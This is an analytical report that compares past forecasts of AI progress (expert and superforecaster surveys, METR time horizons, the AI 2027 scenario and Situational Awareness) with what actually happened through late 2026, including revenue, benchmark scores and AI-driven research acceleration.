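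The climate forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024. It actually cost $7.50, and the domain experts' forecast was even further off. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured about 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, for log errors of −5.0 and −5.9.

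These results fit the idea that people underestimate what a technology can do in a test and overestimate how fast companies build and sell it. Hydrogen and carbon-capture plants need money, permits and construction crews, while one good model is enough to raise a benchmark score. But there are only two missed climate forecasts here, and the carbon-capture total was so small that one large plant opening on time could have multiplied it.

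The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their field better, and the climate experts may have been unlucky. Another possible explanation is that specialists are more optimistic about their own subject, and optimists happened to be right about AI from 2022 to 2025.

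Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the trend. Many of the questions were well suited to these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median of all participants' forecasts beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

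The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophic risk to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. So the AI results don't show that people who worry more about AI are better or worse forecasters. Forecasting two or three years ahead may also take different skills from forecasting to 2100, and 38 questions are a small sample for judging anyone's ability.

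### Forecasts still open

The next large batch of XPT questions settles in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Both groups forecast too low on all four settled AI questions, and superforecasters by more, so the 1% is less credible than the 9%. Another forecast for 2030 has already proved too low. Cotra notes that both groups expected the most expensive training run of that year to cost $100 million to $180 million, and GPT-4.5 cost more than twice the upper figure in 2025.

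Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates much further away. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 for proving theorems fit for a top journal. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, had the latest date of all the tasks, 2050, which was 27 years away. Both XPT groups had given the July 2025 Olympiad result less than a 10% chance, so the survey's dates for mathematics are probably too late as well. That result is weak evidence about house wiring, and the 2016 answers on laundry are a reason not to make the wiring date earlier just because AI has improved at mathematics faster than expected.

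The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2047 date depends so much on how the survey asked that it is hard to say how far to adjust it. Respondents who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. A third group, asked a nearly identical question about all occupations instead of all tasks, put it at 2116.

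## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026: test scores, revenue and public concern

Forecasters who underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022 had little evidence to work from. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show how well people had adjusted after two years of surprises. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast eleven indicators for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close. Their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and their forecast of public concern was about three times too high.

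Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, so scepticism about AI can't explain their low forecasts.

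### Test scores in 2025

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
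| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The starting scores include o3's results, which OpenAI announced during the survey. About a third of respondents answered before the announcement, so they started from much lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only just, which suggests a slight tendency to forecast too low. The tendency may be a little stronger than these results show, because the RE-Bench outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

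The clearest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasts were too low. Some respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because they might draw scrutiny, but the companies published them.

The median forecast for the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but scores stopped near 81%. Respondents had expected companies to work hard on a prominent benchmark and scores to climb quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and was puzzled by the result. In its own tests, however, the models had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required one model to do slightly better than all of them combined.

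Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. AI Futures Project observed that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. But people who expected human-level AI much later forecast the same benchmarks about as well, which undercuts that inference.

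### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, a log error of +0.93. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure.

If respondents multiplied the supplied figure by the growth they expected, the error divides neatly:

| Part of the error | Assumed | Actual | Log error |
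|---|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | +0.45 |
| Growth over the year | 3.4 times | 4.8 times | +0.48 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.93 |

For the median forecast, the outdated baseline therefore explains roughly half of the miss.

Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when a company is growing. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Any confusion probably made little difference, because anyone who multiplied the supplied baseline by a growth rate would have reached the same number under either reading.

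Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI's inputs in the Bio Anchors report, came third in the survey. Her test-score forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low. She remarked that this pattern was the reverse of the common view. She suspected she had made the usual errors in earlier years but had not recorded clear forecasts to check.

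Her remark fits the group as a whole less well, because its test-score forecasts tended to be slightly too low. The revenue result is harder to reconcile with the common view. Epoch AI sees it as a sign that AI may be becoming useful faster than even optimists expected, though high revenue doesn't necessarily mean widespread use.

### OpenAI's risk levels and public concern

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The company's 2023 safety framework had four levels, from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65% that model autonomy would do the same. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three rose. (The fourth question, on persuasion, was void.)

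Those probabilities imply about one and a half rises, but three occurred. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The biggest miss was on weapons, where many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. Three related judgments by one company aren't enough to establish a forecasting bias. The judgments are also mostly about what models can do, so predicting them is closer to forecasting capabilities than to forecasting how safely companies manage their models.

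On public concern, respondents forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2% and the outcome was about 0.625%, a log error of −1.7. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected job losses to alarm people.

This was the survey's largest proportional error, but the percentages involved are tiny. In a poll of a thousand people, 0.6% is six people, and the exact figure depends on which months an analyst averages. Epoch AI suspects that many survey respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The question also measures general worry about AI poorly, since a person can be quite worried about AI and still name inflation as the bigger problem.

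### An expert panel that expected less

The AI Digest respondents chose to take part because they were interested in AI forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a broader group for LEAP. Each month it asks its experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public a new set of questions. Some of the superforecasters came from a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

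For numerical questions, panelists give the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their distribution, and many explain their reasoning. Not every panelist answers every time. The institute repeats some questions, so it can compare the same people's answers as AI changes.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panelists' late-2025 forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than expected.

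However, the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. Each additional problem solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points. The forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still too low, but it looks more reasonable when counted in problems than in percentages.

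### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's mathematics forecast covers a much longer period. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

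About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Interpolating between the panel's answers for 2030 and 2040 implies a 50% chance of such a solution by about 2037, eleven years after the first one.

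A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That problem was Navier–Stokes, and a rival company solved it about two months after the year and a half had passed.

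Panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They doubted that a system good at contest problems could produce a new idea, and some thought AI would need an entirely different design. Many also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so they considered the early dates almost impossible however good AI became. Their low numbers for 2027 therefore partly reflected the prize rules. The two-year wait can't explain much of the 2040 forecast, which left plenty of time for an award.

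Other researchers expected an even longer wait. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, had given only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new mathematical insights.

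### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model by its time horizon. It pays skilled people to attempt a range of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need for a task rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter.

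METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model can do any two-hour job. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues who know it well. Even on tasks like these, success is uneven. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

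In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 2019 to 2025 trend at slightly less than two doublings a year, so the panel roughly extended the long-run trend. The recent trend was faster, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

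*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 20, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon doubled at that rate from 1.5 hours in April, it would be about 7.5 hours at the end of December, more than twice the median expert's forecast. It would pass eight hours in January 2027, or earlier if counted from the Mythos preview. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

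The same report gives public models a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This can't be compared directly with LEAP's 80% forecasts, but it is a good check on Cotra's. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. She concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

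Judged by METR's November figures, her January forecast was more accurate than her March correction. At the reported growth rate, the 27-hour horizon would reach about 35 hours after six more weeks, which is within her January range and far below 100 hours. The comparison is complicated because METR changed its tasks, and her March guess was about tasks like the old ones. She had also doubted that METR could measure such long horizons.

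Even on a fixed set of tasks, the level of METR's time horizons is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of growth are easier to check than forecasts of the level.

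Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models have already passed through the easy range, so if their horizons are still doubling as fast or faster, their abilities must be improving faster than the chart shows.

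### Long tasks and ordinary work

A forecast can be too low on METR's measure without being too low on how much AI helps in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work. One extrapolation, based on general benchmark scores, gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam's reported ratios imply about 12 minutes for actual work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

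The extrapolation was probably too high even for METR's own tasks, because two months later METR reported about the same number of hours at 50% success, a lower standard. Naam also discusses two objections to his comparison. Some of the tasks employees give an AI may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other companies. These could narrow the gap, but only very large effects would close it, since it is over a hundredfold.

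METR found a similar difference when it tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

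LEAP's horizon forecasts were about METR's tasks, so they were still too low. But a forecaster could have predicted the benchmark badly and still had a sensible view of how much office work AI could do.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters' predictions were the furthest off, and the public's were also much too low. AI experts did better, but their predictions were still too low. He found that those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen, which is a pace multiplier of between 0.33 and 1.

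That judgment is too favorable to some leaders. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It did not. Todd's rule seems better suited to forecasts of particular capabilities than to statements like Musk's.

Todd's own LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by then and 97% in 2030, but the actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above average. He gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2, both above his forecast.

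He also lists forecasts that held up. For three of the five LEAP forecasts he scored, the outcome was within his range or on course to be, and the other two forecasts were too low. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon seemed on track in October. He and most other forecasters had also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought about low test scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, and the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

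He found widespread underestimation even though the AI Digest medians for 2025 were close to the actual results, mainly because the forecasters were different. The AI Digest group had assumed the faster trend before LEAP's panelists did. On FrontierMath, the median AI Digest respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who answered at least seven months later and was on the optimistic side of LEAP, expected 32% by the end of 2026.

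Todd's comparison also covers most of 2026, when AI solved famous mathematical problems that the AI Digest survey hadn't asked about. The survey respondents underestimated revenue, as did most of the forecasters Todd considers.

The timing of his review exaggerates the bias somewhat. Many of the forecasts he scored were for the end of 2026. In October he could already identify some that were too low, but quantities below their forecasts still had two months to catch up. For example, he thought his own forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for leading AI companies by the end of the year might prove too high. Counting the misses in January 2027 would be fairer, though the gaps on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize question are too large for the extra months to matter.

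### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Futures Project and AI Digest opened a second survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on January 25, and its results depend on each quantity's value at the end of the year. Cotra published forecasts for several similar quantities in January, which give an idea of how a well-informed forecaster had adjusted after 2025. The table compares her medians with the latest figures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its latest score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026.

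| Quantity | Late 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone (July) |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | Not yet settled |

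All three quantities with new figures have passed her forecasts or very likely will. The first two misses are small. Revenue is likely to be the largest miss again, even though she raised her forecast after getting it badly wrong the year before. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by December, and Todd reports that the companies passed that by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario underestimated the largest company's revenue.

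Todd's forecast of $225 billion is harder to judge. Revenue grew at least 3.3-fold between December 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, $100 billion would become about $235 billion in another five months, so his forecast will be right only if growth barely slows. Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue so consistently that $110 billion looks too low, but $225 billion may already correct for most of that bias.

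Cotra also thought it unlikely that an AI would be able to write a publishable paper for a leading theoretical computer science or mathematics journal from scratch by the end of 2026. The Navier–Stokes solution makes that look wrong too. Her forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the top problem seems the most likely to prove too high, since the previous year's 2% forecast was more than three times too high.

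### LEAP's dates for general AI

LEAP's long-range forecasts have changed little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 on the scale is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89.

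In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

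The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster's date is 2047. Because of that assumption, the overall chance by 2050 is lower than 50%. Combining the experts' medians gives about 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057, though this method is only approximate.

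The AI Digest respondents' median for a broader kind of human-level AI was 2030, so the two groups differ by about two decades. LEAP's forecasts of difficult coding, mathematics and time horizons were all too low, which is a reason to move its AGI date earlier. It is hard to say how much earlier, because its definition of AGI covers every office occupation, and the models that exceeded those forecasts still fell short on judgment and on Epoch AI's ordinary work tasks.

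## Two published scenarios, graded category by category

Unlike a survey, which collects separate numbers from many people, a scenario is one story in which a few people fit chips, revenue, research and politics onto a single calendar. Its errors therefore show which parts they expected to move too fast and which too slowly. Readers and writers have graded two such scenarios in detail, *AI 2027*, from April 2025, and *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. Both scenarios predicted very fast progress. Their forecasts were about right for computing power, too high for some other quantities and too low for others. The most important forecast in *AI 2027*, how much AI would speed up AI research, looked far too high in February 2026 and slightly too low by November.

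### How the pace multiplier works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI takes over the company's programming in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond any human, by the end of the year.

AI Futures Project grades a forecast by dividing the time a change takes in the scenario by the time it took in reality. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out on April 3, 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. That is 32% to 48% of the scenario's pace, depending on which day in June the scenario means. The group's own grade was 44%.

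That grade soon went out of date. Valuations jump when companies raise money, and by spring 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, thought the leading companies were close to the $1 trillion valuation the scenario gives for April.

### The grades from February and August 2026

AI Futures Project first graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026.

| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened | Verdict |
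|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Computing power | Several forecasts | Close to forecast, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Behind |
| AI's speed-up of software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Little above the level first assumed for early 2025 | Far behind |

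The coding score was the clearest over-forecast. *AI 2027* forecast that it would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. At the end of the year it was still about four points below that forecast. The AI Digest respondents also forecast this score too high, but they forecast revenue far too low, whereas *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was only about 10% too low.

Progress averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace across categories. If that continued, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

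Grouping the forecasts by category keeps the many forecasts of computing power from dominating the result. Without it, the median pace would be 84%. But a critic of the scenario argued that even 65% was too generous, because the whole scenario depends on the speed-up of research, which was graded at only 17%.

METR's 80% time horizon received two grades. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, so that forecast was about right. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally drawn on their graph, which contained an error, so the graph's forecast was too high.

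In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. Their largest error was now public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they suspected it was a poor measure because AI did seem more prominent than a year earlier. The AI Digest respondents, another group with an interest in AI, also overestimated public concern.

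The August review also covered predictions without numbers. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects under state direction in mid-2026, and AI Futures Project saw no sign of that. The scenario's leading company is also secure against organised cybercriminals and insiders, and the graders doubted that any real company was. But they thought the scenario was about right to put the best Chinese models some six months behind.

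### Did the authors expect their own scenario?

Some of the scenario's authors expected events to move more slowly than it described, so a pace of 65% does not necessarily mean that they all forecast too high. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's most likely year for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

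Those medians imply rough paces. The scenario's explosion centres on mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was one year later, which means 39 months, or a pace of about 0.7. Lifland's median for an AI better than the best human programmers was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario, which gives a pace of 0.33 to 0.40. So the February grade was close to what Kokotajlo expected and well above what Lifland expected. The multiplier measures reality against the scenario, and can't by itself show whether the people who wrote the scenario were biased.

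The group was also grading itself. The February grades don't look especially lenient, since it published its calculations and gave itself 17% on the most important forecast. In August, however, it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on coding. A deeper problem is that nobody can observe the speed-up of research directly, so the group had to estimate the outcome as well as the forecast, and its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 kept changing.

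### How a new starting point changes the grade

Suppose AI was making software research 10% faster in April 2025, and a forecaster expected research to be 90% faster by the end of 2026. (The 90% comes from the scenario, and the other figures are invented.) The extra speed would have to double about every 6.6 months, so the forecaster would expect 1.36 doublings by the end of 2025, making research 26% faster.

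By then the best estimate is 12%. Going from 10% to 12% is about a quarter of a doubling, which gives a pace of 0.19. If new evidence showed that the April figure was really 3%, the extra speed would have quadrupled, which is two doublings, and the pace would be 1.47. The forecast would go from far too fast to too slow without any change in the estimate for the end of 2025.

However, the level is still less than half of what the forecaster expected. Something similar happened when AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Lifland has pointed out that the 17% came mostly from this correction and is weak evidence of how fast the speed-up had grown. Predicting when AI will automate research requires both the level and the growth, and the forecast for the level was still too high.

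### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Much stronger evidence arrived in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

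The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier results being understated, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

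METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, though METR takes no payment for such work. The public models alone are weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in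 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they would fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make the acceleration look lasting.

### From behind the scenario to five months ahead

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the extra growth in the index and 0.8 is the share of that growth due to AI. In their scenario, AI speeds up progress by that much about five months later, in spring 2027.

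The forecasters whose scenario had just looked too fast predicted too little acceleration here. In August even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November. If METR is right, the acceleration was at least that large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

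Whether actual progress is ahead of the scenario still depends on which of METR's estimates one uses. The scenario's speedup of 1.9 times at the end of 2026 applies only to software progress, which is one of several sources of better models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. By the same reasoning, a speedup of 1.9 times in software means about 1.45 to 1.6 times overall. METR's main estimate of 1.7 is above that range, but its estimate that includes other developers' models gives about 1.3 (1 + 0.8 × 0.4), which would put actual progress behind the scenario.

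Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the speed-up of individual researchers must be much larger than the speed-up of progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. In her simple model, research output is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power, so making software progress two to three times as fast with the same computers requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She raises this to about tenfold today, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

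Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Their agreement with Cotra's result is weak support for it, because staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and her result is sensitive to her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the initial requirement would be roughly three- to fivefold. All of these figures are far above the speed-ups that researchers have measured in trials with software developers.

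Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the old pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

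### Where the authors' forecasts stand now

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations give an arrival date for the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's figure of 1.7 times.

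Their past revisions are a reason to expect these dates to move again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and in August it moved to November 2027. His median therefore became about two years earlier in less than a year, all before METR's report. Lifland's August median was still January 2030.

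The report also changed minds outside the group. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who had argued that AI was becoming useful only slowly, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay forecast AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, and an arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026 one reader had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against the evidence. Around June 2026 another reader, also working with Claude, graded eight of its predictions and rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

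Aschenbrenner's forecast for effective compute was the most accurate. He expected training compute and software efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. Together, these would increase effective compute tenfold a year, which is close to the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI's growth rates imply and four times the yearly growth in Cotra's 2020 report. Investment in data centres and chips exceeded his forecast.

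Aschenbrenner forecast annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. This was the clearest miss in the March evaluation, where the highest revenue figure found was about $60 billion, a log error of −0.7. But the deadline was still three months away, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The forecast was about right if it meant the leading companies combined. If it meant one company, it was too high by at most a factor of two, since the larger of the two had at least half the total.

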